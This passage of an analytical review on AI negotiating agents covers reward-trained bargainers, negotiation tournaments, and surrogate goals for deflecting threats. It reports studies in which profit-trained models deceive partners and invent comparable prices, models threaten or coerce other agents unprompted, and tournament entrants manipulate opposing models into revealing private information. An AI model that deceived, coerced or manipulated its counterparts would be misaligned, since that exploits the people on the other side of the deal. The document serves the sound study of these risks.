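The trained buyer's skill carried over only partly to the unfamiliar model. Both buyers earned roughly half as much reward against the GPT-5.4 seller as against the neutral one, so much of the trained buyer's drop reflects a tougher opponent. But the trained buyer's deal rate also fell from 92% to 75%, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's barely changed. Apparently, the trained buyer had learned how far it could push one particular seller.

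The study does not report what the sellers earned, but the table allows an estimate. The two sides' shares of a deal add up to 1, so the seller's average share is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's reward excluding penalties.

| Seller | Share with trained buyer | Share with GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Insulting | 0.23 | 0.41–0.51 |
| Unyielding | 0.27 | 0.04–0.07 |

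The trained buyer gives the most to the seller that refuses almost everything and the least to the one that begs. The researchers did not train a seller to exploit their buyer, but these estimates suggest that such a seller would learn to be more stubborn. With the GPT-5.4 buyer, stubbornness leaves the seller almost nothing, although the buyer gives up its own gains too.

The estimates also show the trained buyer gaining at the expense of sellers who pose no threat. It closed as many deals with the neutral seller as the GPT-5.4 buyer did, so its extra gain came almost entirely out of the seller's share. With the GPT-5.4 seller, it earned 0.23 more than the GPT-5.4 buyer, but the seller earned about 0.39 less because more talks failed.

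### Better prices and less honesty

The false claim about the cologne budget raises the question of whether training for profit also teaches deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with negotiations over cheap groceries. In each round, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so every failed negotiation missed a profitable deal. Afterward GPT-5.2, which was given both limits, rated each side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest).

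Models without special training already misled their partners. In five of them, agents that knew both sides' limits had average deception scores between 1.0 and 1.3 when their partner knew only its own limit. The deception did not help them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took only 29% of the surplus as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, and, as in the simulated car sale, extra information left the agent that had it worse off.

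Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with its own share of the surplus as the reward, using two versions of the learning algorithm. On a scale where the seller's limit is 0 and the buyer's is 1, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 0.45. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35. Training the seller had a larger effect on the partner:

| Effect of training the seller | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
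|---|---|---|
| Average price | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Deal rate, percentage points | −13 | −28 |

The second algorithm pushed the average price to 1.025, above the buyer's limit. The buyer, an untrained copy of the model, went from gaining 63% of the surplus on average to losing 3%.

The honesty scores may partly measure hard bargaining instead of lying. In one printed example, a trained seller asks $7.00 for a bag of salt, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and proposes that they discuss "a mutually agreeable deal". The judge gave this seller 0, the score for an outright lie, although its opening message contains no false statement about its costs. The judge also saw a second round, which the paper does not print. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the trained agents' language as bland and say the problem lies in the offers.

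It is also uncertain how general the effect is. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward business goals raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The run was short, and a longer one might have had more effect.

The judge also rated each negotiator's trust in its partner from 0 to 4, and training had opposite effects on the two roles. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained sellers' scores fell by 0.40 with the first algorithm and 0.65 with the second. The trained buyers' scores rose by about 0.11 in the same condition, so training can make a buyer slightly more trusting even as it makes the buyer less honest.

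Training both sides together did not restore balance. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had one model play both roles against itself, and it became much more aggressive as a seller than as a buyer, even though it gained in one role whatever it lost in the other. An owner who used this model to buy would therefore have a weaker negotiator than its training in both roles suggests. With the second algorithm, the average price in self-play rose by 0.215 when only the buyer knew both limits, despite the buyer's advantage in information. Total welfare fell from 0.900 to 0.831 of the available surplus because more talks failed. When neither side knew the other's limit, the price rose by 0.225, total welfare fell by 0.08, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.43.

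### Firm limits, politely stated

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* is more encouraging about firmness. Its training method, SocialRL, rewards a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for how well the final agreement serves the model's owner. The trained agent states clear limits in courteous language, a style the researchers call polite commitment. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of language before and after training.

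| Game | Polite, before | Polite, after | Firm, before | Firm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a listed item | 53% | 51% | 3% | 23% |
| Dividing camping supplies | 16% | 59% | 1% | 11% |
| Agreeing a job contract | 35% | 40% | 2% | 43% |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 8% | 36% | 2% | 2% |

Training also changed the agent's actions. Before training, this model was the buyer that paid $275 for an item with a $209 target. In the same negotiation after training, it offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and bought the item for $190. In the job game, explicit rejections rose to about 20% of its actions, compared with at most 3% before training in the games the researchers analyzed. When dividing supplies, the agent kept what it valued most and conceded mainly on the rest.

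Firmness did not always lead to fewer agreements. In the game with books, hats and balls, 0.5% of talks failed after reinforcement learning, compared with 4.5% for a version that had only learned from examples. In a scheduling game, however, the agent arranged a meeting 74% of the time, compared with 92% for a version without scheduling practice. The meetings it arranged suited its owner better.

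Politeness did not make the agent truthful either. After learning from examples, the buyer mentioned market prices or comparable items in 30% of its messages, up from 4%. The game supplied no such information, so the buyer invented some of these comparisons. The researchers treat this as a limitation.

The reward itself does not encourage restraint either. In the games with several terms, it follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a fair and efficient reference deal. Suppose this deal is worth 0.6 of the maximum to the agent. The curve gives it a reward of 0.54 and gives a deal worth 0.8 a reward of 0.82. If failure earns nothing, the agent should give up the fair deal to try for the better one as long as the risk of failure is below 34%. The cutoff would be 25% if the reward were equal to the deal's value, so the curve encourages the agent to press harder around the fair deal. The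 reward does not include the partner's payoff.

The study does not report how the agent's partners fare, so it is unclear whether the agent is firm without being aggressive. In a negotiation over price alone, any money the buyer saves comes from the seller, however polite the buyer is. When several terms are negotiable, an agent can insist on what matters most to it and still leave its partner better off.

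Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, measured both sides' results in such a setting. They trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes to sell contracts with seven to ten terms, then tested them against two held-out buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows how training changed each side's results for the two largest sellers. Each side's utility runs from 0 to 1. The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model.

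| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | Base | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | Base | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12B | Triple | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | Triple | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the base learning rate, about nine tenths of the seller's gain came from the buyer, and the small changes in the total could be due to chance. At triple that rate, the sellers gained at least as much and the total clearly rose. The buyers lost less, but still did worse than they had against the untrained model. The same selfish reward can therefore produce sellers that take different amounts from others. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so the learning rate may not explain the difference.

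An agent can also earn a good average score by doing well against only one kind of partner. The smallest seller, trained at ten times the base rate, improved its average score by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap for other versions of the same size was 0.03 to 0.08. Both of its training partners were also GPT models, so it may have learned habits that work on that family. Because the test used only one model per family, the larger gap could instead come from something peculiar to GPT-5.6-Terra.

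This study's reward also treats failure differently from the cologne buyer's. A seller that reaches no deal receives −0.3, less than it would get from the worst possible contract. This discourages the deadlocks that selfish agents fall into, but it also gives the seller a reason to accept almost any terms from a buyer that refuses to concede. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test their sellers against a hardball negotiator.

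## Tournaments against strangers

Tabacof and Joglekar tested their sellers on two buyers that the sellers had not faced in training. A tournament can pit an agent against hundreds of unfamiliar partners, each designed by someone with different ideas about bargaining. In the MIT negotiation competition and the Concordia Contest, entrants built language agents around a shared model, so the agents differed in their instructions or surrounding code. Bergemann and colleagues instead gave different models the same instructions.

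### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents, later publishing the results in PNAS. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) traces the design to Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did well in the prisoner's dilemma.

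Entrants practiced on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents then bargained over a used table. Entrants could revise their prompts after seeing the results, and 197 agents took part in the final round, where they negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations over the two rounds. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The organizers instructed it to forget its knowledge of negotiation and follow the entrant's prompt.

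In the chair sale, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell the chair to a store for $40. Any price in between left both better off, for a total surplus of $80. An agent's score, called value claimed, was the difference between the price and its own alternative, or zero if the talks failed. The two contracts had several terms that mattered more to one side than to the other. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and received 500 if there was no deal. The organizers measured value created as the sum of the two sides' points. Agents also rated their satisfaction afterward on a questionnaire designed for people.

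GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own needs, for example by opening with an ambitious price). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts, and these scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

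The warmth and dominance scores don't measure how readily an agent concedes. An agent called Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance because its prompt told it to build rapport, but also to open with an extreme demand and never reveal its limit. It exploited one buyer by selling it the chair for $126, with a small cushion included, although the buyer had mentioned the store's price of $120. Therapist 2.0's style resembles the polite commitment that SocialRL's agents learned in training, so the competition's results for warmth are only indirect evidence about conciliatory agents.

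### What warmth gained and what it cost

The table shows how results changed with 50 additional points of warmth. The figures are calculated from the organizers' statistical estimates, which hold the agent's dominance and its partner's style constant. The furniture results are in dollars and the contract results in points.

| | Table | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result, all talks | $37.34 | $27.64 | 1,634 | 1,900 |
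| Change for the agent, all talks | +$6.00 | +$3.00 | +112 | +228 |
| Change for its partner, all talks | +$13.50 | +$4.50 | +149 | +325 |
| Change for the agent, completed deals | −$6.00 | −$1.00 | −33 | −88 |
| Change for its partner, completed deals | +$6.00 | +$1.50 | +41 | +84 |

Warm agents earned more overall because they closed more deals. In the final round, a 50-point increase in warmth was associated with a deal rate about 11 percentage points higher. Warm agents got slightly worse terms in those deals, although the difference for the chair could be due to chance. Their partners gained roughly what the warm agents gave up. In every scenario, an agent's warmth helped its partner more than it helped the agent.

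Reaching more deals on worse terms was still worthwhile in the rental talks, because a completed contract was worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for a failure. The extra deals added about 260 points to a warm agent's average, while the worse terms reduced it by about 55.

Value created rose by about 270 points (8%) in the employment talks and 520 points (14%) in the rental talks. Almost all of this increase also came from the higher deal rate. In completed deals, an agent's own warmth had no clear relation to the joint total, so warm agents did not find better trades.

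The partner's satisfaction rose by between a quarter and half a point, from averages between 4.4 and 5.0. In completed deals the rise was at most 0.02. Partners' ratings depended heavily on whether they reached a deal and very little on the agent's warmth once they had. A partner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploited it.

Dominance mattered mainly in the chair sale, where a dominance score 50 points higher was associated with $3 more for the agent across all talks and $4 more in completed deals. In the employment talks, the same difference was associated with 28 more points for the agent in completed deals but no clear gain overall. Dominance had no clear benefit in the table and rental talks. It also had no clear relation to the deal rate in the final round after adjusting for warmth.

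Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents reached an impasse more often. The estimates suggest that this was due more to their coldness than to their firmness. An agent called The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, demanded $140 for a chair from a buyer who could get one for $120, and the buyer left. According to MIT Sloan, partners walked away from this agent so often that it struggled to claim value.

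These effects are real but small. Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1% of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations. The styles were also not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each term and its walk-away point before bargaining, which suggests that skill mattered as well as style. Some entrants also manipulated opposing models into revealing private information, so an agent that trusts whatever its partner writes can be exploited however well it bargains.

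### Why the mix of opponents matters

An agent's tournament score is an average over the opponents who entered, so a different field can produce a different winner. In an invented example, agents bargain over the $80 surplus in the chair sale. Two warm agents get $40 each. When a warm agent meets a hard one, the hard agent gets $60 and the warm agent gets $20. Two hard agents never agree, so both get nothing.

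| Share of hard opponents | Warm agent's average | Hard agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36 | $48 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 |
| 80% | $24 | $12 |

The hard agent wins when most opponents are warm, because it has many partners to exploit. When most opponents are hard, they keep failing to agree with one another, so the warm agent wins even though it never earns more than a hard partner in any single negotiation. If entrants could switch styles after seeing the results, they would move toward an even mix, where neither style has an advantage. Smithline and colleagues' method is designed to find such equilibria in the choice of negotiator.

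The reversal depends on the hard agents leaving warm partners some of the $80. If they took all of it, the warm agent would earn half as much as the hard one, whatever the mix of partners.

The ranking also depends on whether warm agents ever walk away. Suppose they walk away from half of their talks with hard agents. A warm agent then averages $10 from a hard partner instead of $20, and a hard agent averages $30 from a warm partner instead of $60. The warm agent now averages $10 more than the hard agent, whatever the mix of partners. But walking away has also reduced the warm agent's own earnings, so a high rank does not prove that an agent earned as much as it could have.

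The two rounds of the MIT competition offer a rough check on the illustration. Entrants who competed in both made their prompts colder and more dominant for the final. The illustration implies that warmth should have become more valuable in this harder field. In the furniture sales, however, the estimated gain from warmth halved between the table and the chair, and dominance began to help. The comparison is inconclusive because both the item and the prompts had changed.

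The model matters too. Between 31% and 37% of final-round talks failed in each scenario, so a friendly manner had many chances to rescue a deal. In TERMS-Bench, too, GPT-4o-mini closed far fewer of the possible deals than newer models did. If talks between stronger models rarely fail, warmth can save few deals, and the worse terms it brings may outweigh that benefit. Nobody has repeated the competition with stronger models.

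Curhan also cautions, as Walsh reports, that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however coldly the other side treats it. Warmth would then do less to keep the talks going, and a hard-bargaining agent would be less likely to drive the other party away.

### The Concordia Contest

The MIT agents negotiated with one partner at a time. The Concordia Contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, placed agents in groups and tested cooperation more broadly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from 25 teams. Each team wrote code around Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The code could store memories, do calculations and decide what the model read before it acted. Agents described their intentions in ordinary language, and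 a language model acting as game master decided what happened.

The contest used five kinds of game:

- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Friends with different tastes try to choose the same pub.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Reality-show contestants talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt.

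In each game, an agent played as either a visitor or a resident. A visitor joined a group made up mostly of characters designed by the organizers, which tested whether it could adapt to others' ways of cooperating. A resident belonged to a majority made up of its own copies, with a few of the organizers' characters among them. When those characters were uncooperative, this tested whether the copies could withstand them. The characters included naive altruists, stubborn types and conditional cooperators. Most were open to cooperation, but some of the final scenarios included groups that were not.

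The resident games are partly self-play, and two teams' agents tried to take advantage of this. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether copies were present. They finished 20th and 23rd in a ranking of 26 that included a simple baseline agent.

Teams had two months to improve their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the final versions with new partners on 14 held-out scenarios. These scenarios had unfamiliar characters and different times, places and numbers of players, but kept the same five kinds of game.

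### What the agents found hardest

An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. The organizers treated this as a measure of cooperation because they had built most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat the baseline. A low score could mean that others exploited the agent or that it failed to cooperate with willing partners.

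Before the contest began, the organizers labeled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labeled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Smith and colleagues single out persuasion and norm enforcement as the main gaps. Persuasion most separated the best agents from the baseline, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, that is, at recognizing uncooperative acts and penalizing them appropriately.

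This second weakness matters most for a conciliatory agent because reciprocity depends on the same ability. Hsing and colleagues' agents could persuade members of their own team but were trained not to retaliate, so they would have only one of the two abilities.

However, the labels do not separate the abilities very well. Every kind of game except haggling has the persuasion label, so a low persuasion score may partly mean that haggling was easier than the other games. Only the strike and the reality show have the label for discouraging antisocial behavior, and both also require persuasion and calculation. With only 14 scenarios, some other feature of those games could account for part of the difference.

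### How the rankings changed

Several participants said their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that these agents were overfitted to the public scenarios. They don't report rankings from the development phase, so readers can't tell which agents' scores dropped the most.

The baseline and the five best agents from the held-out scenarios then played one another, so the partners changed again. The table gives their Elo ratings, a measure from chess. The larger the gap between two ratings, the more often the higher-rated agent should win.

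| Agent | Held-out rank | Held-out Elo | Final rank | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| Taehun's agent | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| Baseline | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

MegaMind fell from first place to last. It chose whichever of several personalities seemed best suited to counter its opponents. The winner, Taehun's agent, looked for common ground among the other players while also considering its own profit. Perhaps countering opponents worked well against the organizers' characters but badly against other strong entries, though nobody tested this explanation.

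The fall was less dramatic than it looks, because only 26 Elo points separated first from fifth in the held-out scenarios. By the standard formula, that gap gives the leader about a 54% chance of beating the fifth-placed agent. Three other ways of ranking the final games also put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last. Taehun's agent won the final under every method, although its place in the held-out round had ranged from 2nd to 13th depending on the method. The agents and the underlying model stayed the same throughout, so the mix of opponents may have caused the changes in rank, but some of them could be noise.

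### From prompted agents to trained ones

Because the entrants in both contests shared a model, differences in model strength can't explain their results. This makes such tournaments an easy way to find out how a bargaining style fares against many others. But the opponents also shared the model's habits, including how soon it walks away and what persuades it. They were unfamiliar only in their instructions, and a trained agent faces a greater change when it meets another company's model.

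Prompts are also an unreliable way to give an agent a disposition. In the Concordia games, agents lost track of their goals and sometimes acted against the strategy in their code. A bad result may therefore mean that the strategy was poor or that the model did not follow it. The MIT organizers reduced this problem with settings that made GPT-4o-mini follow its prompt closely, but their warmth scores still rate the prompts rather than the agents' behavior.

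Training can produce the opposite problem, in which a model keeps a habit even when instructed to drop it. This happened in the models that Hsing and colleagues and Tennant and colleagues trained. A tournament of prompted agents cannot measure how firmly training instills such a habit.

Neither contest trained a partner to exploit a particular agent. The MIT agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a partner could not learn which of them gave in. A conciliatory agent that ranks well against varied opponents may still do badly against one that has learned how it bargains.

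## Partners who make threats

An agent can walk away from a hardball negotiator or an insulting seller no worse off than before. A threatener takes that option away by promising to harm the agent's owner if the agent refuses. Even the extorters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not hold a partner below the payoff from mutual defection. A threat also creates no surplus. At best, it moves money from one side to the other, and at worst, one side uses its own resources to harm the other. An agent that concedes to avoid conflict will avoid the harm, but it also makes threats against it profitable.

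### What a threat is worth

Suppose a threatener demands 20 dollars, would pay 10 to carry out the threat, and always follows through when refused. Suppose also that the harm would cost the agent's owner 50. If the agent gives in with probability q, the threatener gains on average

20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 10,

which is positive whenever the agent gives in more than one time in three.

| How often the agent gives in | Threatener's average gain | Owner's average loss per threat |
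|---|---|---|
| Never | −10 | 50 |
| 25% | −2.50 | 42.50 |
| 50% | 5 | 35 |
| Always | 20 | 20 |

Once someone has made the threat, the owner loses least if the agent always gives in. Before that, the agent does better with a reputation for refusing. A threatener who knows the agent gives in only a quarter of the time will leave it alone, so the owner loses nothing.

Refusal is risky because some threateners will not know the agent's policy or will not believe it. If the threatened harm is 50 dollars, an agent that always refuses loses less than one that always gives in only if fewer than two in five potential threateners go ahead anyway. If the harm were 500 dollars, the limit would be one in 25, so relying on deterrence is harder to justify when the harm is greater.

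The agent also has to believe the threat, since the threatener would save 10 dollars by not carrying it out after a refusal. If the threatener carried out only half of its refused threats and the agent responded as before, threatening would be profitable whenever the agent gave in more than one time in five.

### Language models as threateners

Some current models make threats without being told to. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused a task. All the developers' models except Anthropic's escalated to threats.

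*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested threats in a negotiation between two agents arranging a meeting for their users. One agent had instructions to coerce the other and tools for imposing costs. It got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it had instructions to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding. The agent scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. The instruction to coerce raised its score in nine of the 18 pairings of models and lowered it in seven.

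A target that holds out can thus make coercion unprofitable, but it also loses the meeting. The coercive runs were limited to eight turns instead of 12, so some of the failed ones might have ended in a meeting with more time. The runs also measure the effect of the instruction to coerce more than the effect of threats, because threats usually came with arguments and two of the six models told to coerce almost never made threats.

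Refusal can have much worse results when the stakes are higher. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes simulated nuclear crises in which none of the three models ever chose accommodation or surrender. Nuclear threats rarely produced compliance, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

### Moving the threat to something harmless

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the damage from refused threats without changing how often the agent refuses. The owner makes the agent care about preventing an event that would not harm the owner, hoping that threateners will threaten that event instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea in 2016. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* named it a year later and gave the example of an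 agent that wants to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

Burning money is a simpler substitute. Suppose a rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can have his agent treat the rival burning 100 dollars of its own money as just as bad as those advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, Bob's business is unharmed.

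This works only if the agent reacts to both threats the same way. Suppose the agent in the earlier example gives in to real threats half the time. The table shows what happens if it takes the threat to burn 10 dollars less seriously than a real threat, just as seriously, or more seriously.

| Threat | Agent gives in | Threatener's average gain | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | 50% | 5 | 35 |
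| Burning money, taken less seriously | 40% | 2 | 8 |
| Burning money, taken equally seriously | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Burning money, taken more seriously | 60% | 8 | 12 |

If the agent takes threats to burn money less seriously than threats of real harm, an informed threatener will keep threatening harm. If it takes them more seriously, the threatener will threaten to burn money instead, but these threats become more profitable and the agent will attract more of them. If it reacts equally to both, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making burning money slightly cheaper for the threatener than harm. For example, if the agent reacted to $9 burned as it does to $10 spent on harm, the threatener would gain $5.50 by threatening to burn money and $5 by threatening harm.

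The agent demands and concedes as much as before, so it does not have to become more aggressive. The change does not make the threatener worse off either. By contrast, an agent that commits to never giving in takes away the threatener's gains, and Baumann warns that threateners might punish such commitments to discourage them. The two sides also do not have to agree on what is fair, which was the difficulty for agents with conflicting norms.

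### Teaching language models to fear burned money

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can react the same way to a real threat and a substitute threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. If the owner refuses, ScamCo threatens to spend a stated sum spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant, or, in the substitute version, to burn the same sum. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore.

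The agent could only give in or refuse. In early trials, some models never gave in to anything, which would have made equal reactions trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming its user, and gives examples of which threats count.
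- **Three steps.** A program calls the model three times, each time with a fresh prompt. The model first checks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the text as a real threat of the same cost. It then responds to the rewritten text without seeing the original.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.
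- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios to respond to threats of burning money as a model without the surrogate goal responded to the real ones. They tested it on the other 32.

The aim was to match a probability, which is harder than matching a single answer. If a model originally gave in to ScamCo's threat of rumors a quarter of the time, it should give in to a threat to burn money equally often. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and averaged the squared difference between the two rates. Even if a model gave in to both threats exactly half the time, chance alone would produce an average of 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the part expected from chance. On the corrected scale, 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 points.

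Fine-tuning matched the intended responses best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to real threats almost unchanged, while the prompt changed them.

The researchers then tested whether the agents had begun to care about burning money even when nobody was making a threat. They used 1,216 more scenarios, in which banknotes might burn by accident or because someone, such as a performance artist, meant to burn them. The table shows roughly how much the probability of intervening changed from its original level.

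| Method | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the prompt | About 9 |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. The prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements.

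Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects. With GPT-3.5, however, only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers, because the model often refused to rewrite the threats. The models in the study are all from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt better.

If detection and rewriting work perfectly, the three-step agent must react the same way in both cases, since it makes the final decision on the same kind of text. But rewriting may be harder outside the test. The ScamCo scenario mentions the cost of spreading rumors before any threat, so the model can easily identify which harm the burned money stands for. A real partner might threaten to burn money without hinting at what it would otherwise have done.

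No threatener in these experiments was trained against the agent it threatened. In the surrogate goal study, every threat was a fixed text, so the results show that models can react almost equally to the two kinds of threat, but not that threateners would switch to the harmless kind. The coercing agents in the scheduling negotiations could respond to their targets' messages, but those targets had no surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. A threatener trained to exploit the agent, and able to choose between burning money and doing harm, would directly test whether threateners switch.

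### Why a threatener might not switch

A threatener that has never heard of the surrogate goal, or thinks it is a bluff, will threaten real harm as before. Baumann points out that this leaves the owner no worse off than without the surrogate goal, provided the agent still responds to real threats as it used to. Oesterheld and colleagues mention but do not test a variant in which the agent gives in to real threats less often, to encourage threateners to target the surrogate goal instead. This would leave the owner worse off against an uninformed threatener, which would meet more refusals and do more real harm.

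Threateners may be hard to convince that a surrogate goal is real because the goal has so few side effects. People often judge what an agent values by what it does, and an agent that never spends anything to stop money from burning, except under threat, gives them little reason to believe that it cares. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes this as a conflict between credibility and non-interference. By this reasoning, the three-step agent's good results in the scenarios without threats also make its surrogate goal harder to believe. One solution is to let other parties inspect how the agent works.

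The threatener may also be able to do the harm for less than the owner assumes, say 6 dollars instead of 10. If the agent gives in half the time, the threatener gains 7 dollars on average by threatening harm but only 5 by threatening to burn 10 dollars, so it keeps threatening harm. The owner could have the agent react just as strongly to a threat to burn slightly less than 6 dollars. But then every threatener could use the cheaper threat, and threatening would pay whenever the agent gave in more than about 23% of the time, instead of 33%. The law can have a similar effect, because threatening to burn one's own money may be legal where threatening violence is not.

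### What the agent still gives away

A surrogate goal does not make the agent less exploitable. In the example, the agent still hands over 20 dollars half the time, and a threatener still gains 5 dollars per threat. The owner saves only the harm from refused threats, so the most conciliatory agents benefit least. The saving is 25 dollars per threat if the agent gives in half the time, 5 dollars if it gives in 90% of the time, and nothing if it always gives in.

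Since refusals now do no harm, an owner might want the agent to refuse more often. If it does so only for threats to burn money, threateners will go back to threatening real harm. If it does so for both kinds of threat, threateners gain less and have less reason to cooperate with the scheme. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore argues that the agent may need to adopt the surrogate goal before anyone decides how firmly it should bargain, so that the agent making the decision actually cares whether the money burns.
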